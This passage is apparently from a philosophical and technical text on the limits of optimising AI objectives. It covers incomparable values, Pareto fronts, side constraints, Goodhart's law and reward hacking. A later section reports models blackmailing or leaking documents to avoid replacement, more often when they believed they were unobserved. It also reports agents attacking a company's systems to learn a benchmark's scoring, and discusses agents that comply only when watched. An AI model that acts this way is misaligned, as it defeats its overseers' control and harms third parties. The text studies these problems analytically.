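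Formal channels can also let more people take part. Someone without a lawyer may find it easier to correct a record online than to organise a campaign. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, add that a formal model, like a published welfare function, can bring out legitimate disagreements about values, but warn that such models concentrate power in their designers' hands. An online form that offers only "my record is wrong" and "I have new evidence" would help Rosa with her sister's money but give her no way to object to counting savings.

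The two sides seem closer than they first appear. A court can order the agency to pay Rosa today, and a later court can overrule the principle behind that order. An optimiser can likewise use an objective that is fixed for this month's claims and open to challenge before next month's. The agonists' objection applies to an agency that treats the current objective as final. Someone still has to decide who may reopen the objective and how, and any rule for that is also open to challenge.

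## Values that share no common scale

Even without a disagreement like the one between Rosa and the agency, a single official who has all the facts may be unable to say which of two plans is better.

Suppose Maya has to choose an AI service that answers patients' medical questions. The open plan keeps every patient's records on a central server and can help 10,000 people a year. The private plan keeps no records, so it can't handle complicated histories and helps only 6,000. Maya has read everything about both plans, and she thinks that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. If she is right, any objective that scores the two plans will misdescribe them, because it must score one higher or both the same.

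### No common unit and no ranking

Philosophers often call values such as privacy and access "incommensurable", but they use the word in several ways. The Pythagoreans first used it for the side and diagonal of a square, because no unit fits a whole number of times into both. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) recommends keeping close to that meaning. Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, and two options are *incomparable* if we can't rank them at all.

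Optimisation often doesn't need a common unit. A patient may be sure that her sight matters more than her sense of smell but unable to say how many times more. Her ranking is enough to choose between outcomes that are certain. When they are risky, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supplies a scale, provided that she can rank every gamble. The serious problem for a utility function is therefore a missing ranking. The lack of a unit does more damage to cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on every gain and loss, including lives.

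Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, held that when people agree about ends, only technical questions about means remain. But he thought that people have many ends, which sometimes conflict, and he called it "demonstrably false" that "some single formula" could harmonise them all (the passage also appears in *Positive versus Negative Liberty*). Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes from Berlin's work that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Conflict alone doesn't establish this, because people may still be able to rank ends that conflict. For example, a family that can't afford both a holiday and a new boiler may know which it needs more.

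### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some options really have no ranking, using the example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Chang later named this the *small-improvement argument*. In Maya's case it has three premises:

1. The open plan is neither better nor worse than the private plan.
2. An open plan that helps 10,100 people is better than one that helps 10,000.
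3. The open plan that helps 10,100 people is not better than the private plan.

If the original plans were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved open plan would then be better than the private plan, which contradicts the third premise. So the original plans aren't equally good, and by the first premise neither is better than the other.

The argument is valid, and the second premise is hard to deny. The other two are more open to question, because Maya has to judge that neither plan is better, which is a stronger claim than that she can't tell which one is. She can still think that numbers matter, and she would choose the open plan if it helped 20,000 people.

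### Ignorance, vagueness and revealed trade-offs

Perhaps one plan is better and Maya can't tell which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and looking after his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how much she would suffer, the choice would still be hard. One could answer that he still wouldn't know how much each thing matters. This answer is hard to refute, but it assumes that correct weights exist without explaining how anyone could discover them.

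Others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Counting the hairs of a borderline bald man doesn't settle whether he is bald, and more facts about the two plans might not settle which is better. It would then be neither true nor false that the open plan is better. The philosopher John Broome argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports many counterexamples to the principle he relied on. A simpler argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that words can be vague. For someone writing an objective, vagueness is nearly as awkward as incomparability, because in both cases no exact weight is the right one.

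Many economists would infer Maya's trade-off from the contract she has to sign. If she picks the private plan, she has acted as if keeping no records were worth at least 4,000 patients. The same reasoning applied to the minister who chose between ways of sharing AI revenue. But as Wang points out, someone who makes such a choice may have preferred the option all along, picked it arbitrarily, or thought about it until she came to prefer it, and a single choice doesn't show which of these happened.

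Several choices are more informative than one. Suppose Maya picks the open plan over the private plan one day and the private plan over an improved open plan the next, but always prefers the improved open plan to the original. No fixed trade-off explains this cycle, but it makes sense if she picks arbitrarily whenever neither plan is better than the other.

Picking arbitrarily can lead to a worse result, though. If Maya starts with the improved open plan, she may swap it for the private plan, then swap that for the original open plan. Each swap seemed acceptable, but together they leave her helping 100 fewer people. Broome answers that choosing the private plan over the improved open plan also meant choosing it over anything worse than the improved plan, including the original. Maya can change her mind, but she can't consistently stand by both decisions. A person or a program could follow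 this rule by remembering which options it has turned down.

### Parity

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, *on a par*. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, but we can still compare them.

Chang argues for this in small steps. An open plan that helped only ten people a year would clearly be worse than the private plan, so the two are comparable. We can then add one patient at a time. She thinks so small a change, on one dimension, can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, the private plan is also comparable with an open plan that helps 10,000. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, they must be on a par.

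Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". By similar steps, we could argue that a million grains of sand are not a heap, because one grain isn't a heap and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. This objection seems strong. The chain may show only that we can't say where comparability stops.

Chang thinks parity matters because a choice needs some comparison to justify it. If the plans are on a par, Maya can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to stick with it. If they are incomparable, nothing justifies choosing either. The economist Amartya Sen sets a weaker condition, that no available option is better, so Maya may choose either plan whether or not parity exists. Parity and incomparability pose much the same problem for an objective, so from here on "incomparable" covers every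 case in which neither option is better and they aren't equally good.

### A set of functions instead of one

No single utility function can represent Maya's ranking. If it gives the original plans the same score, it must rank the improved open plan above the private one, which she does not. If it gives them different scores, it ranks one above the other, which she also does not. Abel and colleagues note that anyone who accepts that a reward can express every goal must deny that any goals are incomparable, whether they involve happiness and justice or breakfast and a walk on the beach.

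A set of functions can do better. Suppose each function counts the people helped, in thousands, and adds a bonus for keeping no records. Maya thinks any bonus from 3 to 5 is reasonable.

| Plan | Score with a bonus of 3 | Score with a bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open, 10,000 people | 10 | 10 |
| Open, 10,100 people | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Open, 12,000 people | 12 | 12 |
| Private, 6,000 people | 9 | 11 |

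One plan now counts as better than another only if every function in the set scores it higher. The improved open plan is better than the original, neither is better than the private plan, and an open plan for 12,000 people is better than all three. These results match Maya's judgements.

Giving each plan a range of scores is not the same as parity. If the original open plan had a range of 9 to 11 and the improved one had 9.1 to 11.1, the ranges would overlap and no longer show that the improved plan is better. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that ranges can't model parity.

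Defenders of a single objective still have a good reply. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that, under fairly mild conditions, one utility function can agree with every ranking a person makes, even if she leaves some pairs unranked. A bonus of 4 does this for Maya. An optimiser using it would never choose a plan she thinks is worse than another. But it would also rank the improved open plan above the private plan, and she doesn't.

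### When people have to pick one answer

RLHF annotators usually have to pick one of two answers. Suppose Maya had to compare the plans this way, and her bonus for privacy varied each time, averaging 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. She would choose the open plan over the private one 50 per cent of the time, and the improved open plan over the private one 58 per cent of the time. She would choose the improved open plan over the original every time.

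The Bradley–Terry formula can't fit all three figures. The first two imply that the improved plan scores 0.32 above the original, so the formula predicts that Maya would choose it over the original only 58 per cent of the time.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves a general version of this. If a perfectly rational person with two utility functions has to pick between incomparable options, and weighs the functions a little differently each time, she looks like someone who makes random errors. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its estimate of her utility would then have no reason to defer to her. If she can answer "neither", deferring is never worse than the robot's other choices. The paper also shows in a simulation that a program can learn two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the chooser may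 keep both options.

It concludes that current methods of collecting preferences are fundamentally flawed. This seems slightly too strong, because the odd pattern in Maya's choices would still show up in a large enough dataset, even though one score per answer couldn't express it. Wang doubts that adding an "incomparable" button would help, since few people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. It might work better to ask a plainer question, such as whether a slightly better version of one answer would settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent should say yes.

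### Keeping the scores separate

Engineers can also keep a separate score for each aim, an approach called *multi-objective optimisation*. The computer discards any option if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The remaining options are *Pareto-optimal*, and together they form the *Pareto front*.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, recommend this approach in reply to *Reward is enough*, whose authors had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal options altogether. Suppose three new designs for Maya's service have these scores out of 10:

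| Design | Access | Privacy | Weighted sum, with weight w on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central records | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Limited records | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No records | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

All three designs are Pareto-optimal. Limited records beat central records only if w is below 0.4, and beat having no records only if w is above 0.6. No choice of w therefore selects limited records, although they are the only design that offers some of both values.

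Limited records can win under a different formula. The product of the two scores is 16 for that option and 0 for the others, and taking the minimum also ranks it first. The example therefore rules out weighted sums but not every single-number score. However, reinforcement-learning agents add up their rewards, and Skalse and Abate show that weighted sums are the only way to merge several rewards into one Markov reward.

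Another argument against the middle design is that tossing a coin between the other two gives an average of 5 for access and 5 for privacy, compared with 4 for each. That is a good reason to reject it if Maya cares only about averages over many clinics. But if she is choosing one design for everybody, the coin toss will leave patients with either no access or no privacy.

Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that learns about each score separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while one that receives only the total has no basis for adapting. They also argue that animals can't combine their drives into a single signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for days. This second argument is less convincing, because a single score could depend on how hungry or hurt the animal is.

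### Recognising a hard choice

An agent that scores every option can always decide. Wang describes rules for allocating livers from deceased donors, one of which ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Whenever a liver arrives, the computer produces a definite order, but someone had already made the hard choice by setting the penalty. Researchers had simulated hundreds of such rules, compared them on deaths, regional inequality and distance travelled, and left policymakers to choose between the best ones.

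A Pareto front doesn't separate the hard choices from the easy ones either. A service that helps 10,000 people and one that helps ten with slightly better privacy can both be on the front, though hardly anyone would struggle to choose between them.

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with different acceptable weights, which would build Maya's set of functions into a machine, but hasn't tested the idea. If the models all favour one option, the agent chooses it. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard and would have to ask a person, pick at random or revise its own aims. A self-driving car can't hand over every hard choice to its passenger, and an agent that revises its own aims might drift away from ours.

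Wang sets language models aside, arguing that they can discuss a hard choice but only play the part of someone making it. That is hard to accept when the models act as agents that spend money and run experiments. There is some evidence, however, that language models often miss conflicts. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 91 invented requests involving conflicting aims, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses recognised the problem and handled it suitably. The set is small and doesn't specifically test for incomparability.

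### Choosing a point on the front

Someone still has to choose from the Pareto front. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that this choice is the question of fairness itself, so finding the front does not answer it. Spizzirri sees only three ways to choose: use hidden weights, break ties arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical at scale. This is a problem for a filter that checks millions of posts, but less so for allocating livers, because people can choose one rule and apply it to thousands of patients.

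Kloumann and Tygert also reject relying on any single number to treat people fairly. They argue that people hold different values and that societies change in ways no manageable objective describes. They also cite a result by the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein. When we estimate three or more unrelated averages, we can lower the expected total squared error by letting each estimate depend on data about the others. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that a single score rewards mixing unrelated data. Mixing does lower the expected total error, but it can worsen the estimate of one particular quantity, which matters if that quantity is a patient's risk.

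They accept a simple objective for a robot vacuum cleaner, but for harder problems they prefer to copy the law by setting prohibitions and reacting quickly when something goes wrong.

### What is left of the objective

If Maya simply doesn't know which plan is better, her problem is representable, because some function ranks the plans correctly and the difficulty is in specifying it. If the plans are incomparable, or "better" is vague, no single function is right, because each one settles a comparison that the right answer leaves open. A set of functions can leave it open, but somebody would have to defend the limits of 3 and 5. Those limits are suspiciously exact, since they imply that the open plan becomes better than the private one at just over 11,000 people.

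The argument most weakens the claim that an objective is authoritative. Suppose Maya's software uses a bonus of 4.2 and picks the private plan. A patient who loses access could point out that with a bonus of 3.8 it would have picked the open plan. Maya can truthfully reply that the private plan isn't worse, but the same is true of the open plan. To explain why the patient should accept the private plan, she would have to say who was entitled to choose and how they chose.

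## Rights and procedures as things to maximise

A patient who loses access under Maya's choice might accept that neither plan was better and still complain that nobody heard her side before the decision. Many people think an authority owes a hearing to each person it judges. A defender of optimisation could reply that a planner can count hearings as easily as it can count patients.

Suppose Dana runs the benefit appeals office in the North, where Rosa is due a hearing. The head of the South's office is about to deny five claimants their hearings to save money. Dana can prevent this only by lending him her one hearing officer, which would leave Rosa without a hearing. If Dana's objective is to maximise the number of people who get their hearings, she should lend him the officer, because five people would then get hearings instead of one.

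### Side constraints

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of objective a "utilitarianism of rights", because it adds up rights violations the way utilitarianism adds up happiness. Nozick thought that rights are *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. On this view, Dana may argue with the head of the South's office or report him, but she may not deny Rosa her hearing. According to Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021), Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives, so the five hearings in the South do not make up for Rosa's loss.

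A side constraint fits the standard form of an optimisation problem. Dana minimises the total number of denials, subject to making none herself, and her only feasible choice is to hear Rosa's appeal. The constraint has to cover only Dana's own denials, because she would have no feasible choice if it prohibited denials by either office.

### Building the duty into the outcome

*Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Some philosophers think that every plausible moral theory becomes a version of it once we describe outcomes properly, and they call this rewriting *consequentialising*. In 1993 James Dreier described the method, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. For example, if the theory treats breaking promises as wrong, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

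This isn't enough for Dana, because five denials are still worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that the usual next step is to let the ranking depend on who is choosing. Dana has a special responsibility for her own actions, so she might count her own denials ten times as heavily as other people's.

| Dana's choice | Her own denials | Other people's denials | Score |
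|---|---|---|---|
| Deny Rosa a hearing | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Hear Rosa's appeal | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Dana now maximises her score by hearing Rosa's appeal, as Nozick's constraint requires.

The ranking may also have to depend on time. Suppose hearing Rosa would leave Dana so short of staff that she would have to deny five other people next month. All the denials would then be Dana's own, so hearing Rosa scores −50 and denying her scores −10. Nozick's constraint still forbids denying Rosa, so to match it the ranking must treat a denial by Dana today as far worse than one next month. Portmore defends rankings that depend on the agent but wouldn't go this far, and thinks someone may break a promise now to avoid breaking five similar promises later.

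In reinforcement learning, objectives already depend on the agent in this way. A reward can depend on the agent's own action, as *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes, so an engineer can penalise the agent's denials and ignore everyone else's. Discounting also reduces the penalty for later denials, but rarely by enough. If the five denials come one step later, the agent compares a penalty of 1 with a penalty of 5γ, and it hears Rosa only if γ is below 0.2. Giving the rule lexicographic priority doesn't help, because the agent still minimises the number of its own denials first, and one is fewer than five.

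### Theories that no ranking matches

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist the recipe. On Brown's definition, a theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of outcomes picks out the right options in every possible choice. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

1. *Agent neutrality.* Which outcomes are right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing. Side constraints break this condition. If the only possible outcomes are that Dana denies a hearing or that her colleague does, Dana must choose the second and her colleague must choose the first.
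2. *No moral dilemmas.* Every choice includes at least one right option. Suppose a theory forbids denying a hearing in any circumstances, and Dana has one officer and two claimants whose deadlines expire today. Whatever she does is wrong.
3. *Dominance.* If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right when x is available. Rules that accept "good enough" options break this condition. Suppose an office may adopt any plan that hears at least 80 per cent as many people as the best plan available. If the plans hear 120, 100 and 80 people, the plan for 100 is acceptable and the plan for 80 isn't. If a plan for 60 replaces the plan for 120, the plan for 80 becomes acceptable, although the plan for 100 is still there.

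Brown doesn't think rankings like Dana's avoid the first problem. If Dana and her colleague each have a ranking, nothing settles how an outcome for her compares with an outcome for him, so there is no single thing that everybody should maximise. This hardly matters to an engineer building one AI system, which needs only its own ranking. It matters more to an agency that wants to give all its offices the same count of denials to minimise, because Dana would then have to sacrifice Rosa.

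Dreier replies to the second problem that theories with dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which each of three options ranks below another, so all three are wrong. An optimiser can't use such a ranking, because numbers can't be ordered in a circle. Given two forbidden options, an optimiser would pick the less bad one and report it as optimal. Dana might make the same choice, but she would also owe the claimant she turned away an apology and an early new date.

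Brown welcomes these failures as good news for consequentialism, because a theory that could absorb every rival would rule nothing out.

### Matching verdicts and matching reasons

Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, grants for the sake of argument that we can rewrite every plausible theory in consequentialist form, and asks why we should. Two theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. Suppose Dana follows a rule, modelled on one that the philosopher Frances Kamm proposes for killing, never to deny one person a hearing to protect the hearings of fewer than 50 others. In her situation, minimising denials with a weight of 49.5 on her own gives the same verdicts. But if Rosa asks why she kept her hearing, the answer under the rule is that she was entitled to it, while under the weighting it is that Dana's own record outweighed five other people's hearings.

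Christopher Howard similarly complains that such rankings rest on a self-indulgent wish to keep one's hands clean. Defenders reply that Dana should prefer not to deny Rosa because Rosa is owed respect. That seems fair, but then respect explains the preference and the ranking only records it. The difference also matters in practice, because Rosa can waive an entitlement to a hearing for the sake of the other five, but a penalty for denials still applies until somebody rewrites it.

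We could also rewrite theories in the other direction, turning utilitarianism into a theory about respect by stipulating that an act respects people if and only if it maximises happiness. So being able to express a theory as maximisation is only weak evidence that morality is about maximising.

Schroeder also argues that goodness and constraints have different structures. Happiness comes in degrees, and more for one person can make up for less for another, while a constraint sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Merging the two makes it easy to overlook acts that are wrong despite having better results, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. Denying Rosa a hearing is another such act. A single ranking that puts every forbidden act below every permitted one puts this denial alongside ordinary shortfalls, such as giving slightly too little to charity.

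Economists and decision theorists often put ethical views into a maximising framework because its tools are useful. Schroeder warns that the framework's defaults then shape the results. Cost-effectiveness analysis in health, for example, starts from a total that ignores who gets the benefit. In 1996 Christopher Murray considered adjusting one such measure, the disability-adjusted life year, for distribution. He cited much evidence that people care about who benefits, but made no adjustment because the evidence conflicted. Officials often rely on such totals without fully appreciating what is left out.

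Decision theorists typically ask how to rank an act with an even chance of fulfilling a duty or being morally neutral. Schroeder replies that for some Kantians no such act exists, because whether an act fulfils a duty depends on the principle behind it, which isn't a matter of chance. Officials do face risks, though. If new scheduling software has a 1 per cent chance of losing a claimant's hearing, a bare prohibition on denying hearings doesn't settle whether an official may use it. The philosopher Seth Lazar rewrites duties as maximisation to handle such risks. This is a sensible use of the method because it doesn't require anyone to believe that maximising explains the duties.

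### The same dividend, voted for or imposed

Amartya Sen distinguished a *culmination outcome*, which is only the final state, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which includes how people reached it. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she wouldn't rush to grab it herself, even though she would end up in the same chair.

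Suppose everyone in two countries gets a yearly dividend of $1,000 from AI revenue. In one country people voted for it, and in the other officials imposed it. A welfare function that depends only on people's shares gives both countries the same score, as it does for the dividends and voluntary payments under Plan B. A planner who cares about the difference can instead score comprehensive outcomes, with a reward that depends on the history and includes a bonus for the vote.

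If the bonus for a vote is worth $100 a person, the planner prefers a dividend that people voted for to an imposed one of the same size, but chooses the imposed one if it is more than $100 a person larger. The planner has in effect put a price on the vote. Giving voting lexicographic priority, so that no amount of money could outweigh it, would remove the price, but the planner could satisfy that priority with a ballot that lists one option. Similarly, an agency could satisfy a right to contest its decisions with a long form and a short deadline.

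The planner also can't choose "a dividend of $1,000 that people voted for". She can impose an amount, or hold a vote and accept the result. Suppose she expects people to vote for $700. With the bonus, that scores 800, while imposing $1,000 scores 1,000, so she has a reason not to hold the vote. Scoring comprehensive outcomes can represent the value of voting, but it leaves the planner to decide whether anyone gets to vote.

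### Rules learned from rewards

Dana can treat a rule as binding, or as a consideration that counts heavily but can be outweighed. Two papers from 2026 argue that an AI system trained on rewards can treat rules only in the second way.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a system governed by norms needs boundaries it won't trade away and an alarm that halts it when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that RLHF provides neither, because it merges all values into one score and then favours whatever scores highest. Any apparent boundary is therefore only a "high-weighted" preference, and the system would give up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101.

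Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, reach a similar conclusion in steps:

1. Training shapes an agent's behaviour only through rewards for behaviour that somebody scores.
2. A reward can teach a rule only as a cost of breaking it, so a large enough gain outweighs the rule.
3. Training imposes this cost only when the scoring picks up a violation. It therefore can't favour an agent that always complies over one that complies only where it would be caught.
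4. Training also rewards finishing tasks. Where an unnoticed violation is the only way to finish, the agent that complies only when watched earns more.
5. Agents in use mostly work unscored, and can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation.

An earlier version of the argument, in Baum, Binkytė and Jahn's *Norms at a Price* (2026), relied mainly on the difficulty of detecting violations. The second step adds that a rule can fail even when every violation is detected, as a speeding fine fails to deter a driver who is in enough of a hurry.

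Suppose an agent that handles benefit appeals gains 3 points by closing a case without a hearing. The penalty is 10 points, but auditors notice only one violation in five, so the expected penalty is 2 and the agent still gains by skipping the hearing. Raising the penalty to 20 makes the expected penalty 4, which protects the claimant in this case but not in one where skipping the hearing gains 5 points. If the agent can tell which cases the auditors will check, no penalty protects claimants in the other cases.

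Writing the rule as a constraint may not avoid this. Safe RLHF, for example, sets a limit on harm but enforces it by adjusting a penalty until the model meets the limit on average.

Baum and colleagues draw their evidence from earlier work by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who put sixteen models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Models from every developer did one or the other at least occasionally, and explicit instructions against it reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was a test.

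A real incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to complete as intended. About 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds but rarely changed their behaviour as a result.

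These cases show that agents sometimes break rules they can state, but not how often, since the simulated companies offered no legitimate way out and the agents in the real incident were mostly instances of an unusually persistent research model. Anthropic's later models reportedly score zero on the blackmail test after training on documents about its principles and stories about ethical AI. Baum and colleagues answer that this result comes from a test, where somebody would notice a violation. Good behaviour in a test therefore can't count against their argument, which makes it hard to refute but limits it to a claim about what tests can prove.

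### Whether people are different

People also learn rules from rewards and penalties. Parents punish only the lies they notice, but some children still grow up to tell the truth when nobody could check. The rewards and penalties a learner receives therefore don't determine what kind of rule they learn.

Sarma replies that evolution shaped human brains without controlling each decision, and left mechanisms that follow their own rules, some of which can override the pursuit of a reward. But a trained model seems similar. Rewards shape its parameters during training, and it normally computes no reward when it answers a user. Sarma would need to show that training can't leave behind a mechanism that works as a boundary, but instead assumes that maximising an objective determines every step such a system takes.

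Baum and colleagues accept that something like a constraint might emerge inside a model, and that their second step doesn't cover training on demonstrations or documents, which doesn't penalise violations. They claim more firmly that behaviour can't show whether a constraint has emerged. We can't watch a colleague all the time either, but we can hold her responsible afterwards, and they argue that a model has no lasting interests that a penalty could affect. That is a good reason not to rely on a model's unobserved conduct, but it doesn't show that the model weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain.

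### Taking the option away

Baum and colleagues would have a core of rules, such as keeping confidences and not tampering with oversight, that no gain to the task should outweigh. They would enforce these rules in the *harness*, the ordinary software that carries out the model's actions, rather than leave the choice to the model. In their example, an email agent handles routine correspondence, but any message to someone outside an approved list goes to a gate, and a person decides on exceptions. Unlike corrigibility, which is a disposition of the system, the gate works whatever the system is disposed to do, and engineers can test it directly.

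Dana's office could block its software from closing a case without a record of a hearing. The software could then not skip Rosa's hearing, even to protect many hearings elsewhere, as Nozick's constraint requires. But the block can check only that a hearing took place, and an agent under pressure to clear cases could schedule three-minute hearings. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a guard that has to interpret content, for example to spot a secret in a paraphrase, needs learned parts, and that a capable model has reason to search for their mistakes. They expect norms that need case-by-case judgement to still depend on the model's dispositions, under human oversight.

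They also recommend rewarding agents for stopping and handing a task back when there is no legitimate way left to complete it. A few agents in the July incident considered alerting a person, but none did, partly because they saw no way to do it.

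## What happens when a measure of a social goal is optimised

Suppose a public fund pays people dividends from AI revenue and handles their claims and questions. Nobody breaks a rule, and everyone agrees that the fund should serve recipients well. The managers can't observe the quality of service directly, so every year they ask recipients to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10 and try to push the average as high as they can.

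### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The popular version, known as *Goodhart's law*, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen:

1. *Regressional.* Every measure contains some noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. Suppose the quality of the fund's offices and the noise in the survey both have a standard deviation of 1 point. An office that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better.
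2. *Extremal.* A pattern that holds for ordinary scores may fail for extreme ones. An office that scores 7 probably does serve people better than one that scores 6. An office that scores 9.9 may be approving every claim without checking it.
3. *Causal.* Acting on the measure can cut its link to the goal. If the managers send the survey the day after the dividend arrives, satisfaction will rise and the service will stay the same.
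4. *Adversarial.* Other people respond to the measure with aims of their own. If office heads earn a bonus for high scores, they may survey only the people whose claims they approved. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The regressional variant alone is disappointing but not harmful, because true quality in the example still rises by half a point for every point on the survey. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors, as in the example, do little damage, but if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, then among the top-scoring offices, those with higher scores tend to give worse service. A few offices that learned to fake near-perfect surveys could produce that pattern.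 The managers would struggle to predict it, since it depends on rare cases.

### When the measure leaves something out

Suppose good service consists of speed and the careful review of refusals, and that people value a point of each equally. The survey measures only speed, because few people can tell how carefully an official reviewed their claim. Staff time limits both, so that s² + r² can be at most 100, where s is speed and r is review. Each extra point of speed therefore reduces the possible review by more than the last.

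| Speed (measured) | Careful review (not measured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

As the managers raise satisfaction, they move down the table. The survey score rises the whole way, while the service improves at first, gets worse after the third row, and ends up worse than it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that if the optimisation settles on a final state, everything the measure omits ends up at its lowest possible level. For example, if a fund scored on speed but not on review still did some review, it could cut a little more and use the time to work faster, so its score would not yet be the highest possible. The proof assumes that increasing anything the measure includes always raises the score, that everything draws on a shared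 resource, and that the optimiser continues until no higher score is possible.

The final state may still be acceptable, for example if people cared little about the careful review they lost. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but they measure only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

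The assumption about shared resources is the easiest to doubt. A wasteful fund could both speed up its service and review claims more carefully, for example by writing clearer forms. The trade-off would then begin only once the fund had no waste left to cut.

### Which stand-ins are always safe

The managers might look for a measure that can never mislead them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if changing behaviour in a way that raises the proxy never lowers the true value.

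One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because the robot then earns more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans or skips each room, because a plan with a higher reward never cleans fewer rooms.

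This safety disappears once the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans the attic and has a one in ten chance of cleaning the bedroom each day earns an average reward of 1.1 and cleans an average of 1.1 rooms a day. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen earns only 1 but cleans 2 rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If we allow every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does. A constant score gives no guidance, and an exact ranking requires someone to have already specified the goal. The theorem covers settings with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that add up step by step. If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor identical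 in ranking to the true goal. Such a proxy would therefore exist for a fund choosing among ten fixed plans, but its managers would need to know the true ranking of the plans to recognise it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would reach either policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from functions that have nothing to do with the goal. That seems right. The theorem shows that optimising a proxy comes with no guarantee, and we need experiments to find out how often it goes wrong.

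### Quality that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement, because asking people is expensive, and called its scores "gold". The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against these. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

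One of their methods, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score then follows a simple curve:

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly the curve bends down. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, and the gain falls to zero at d = 10. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Results from reinforcement learning fit a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d.

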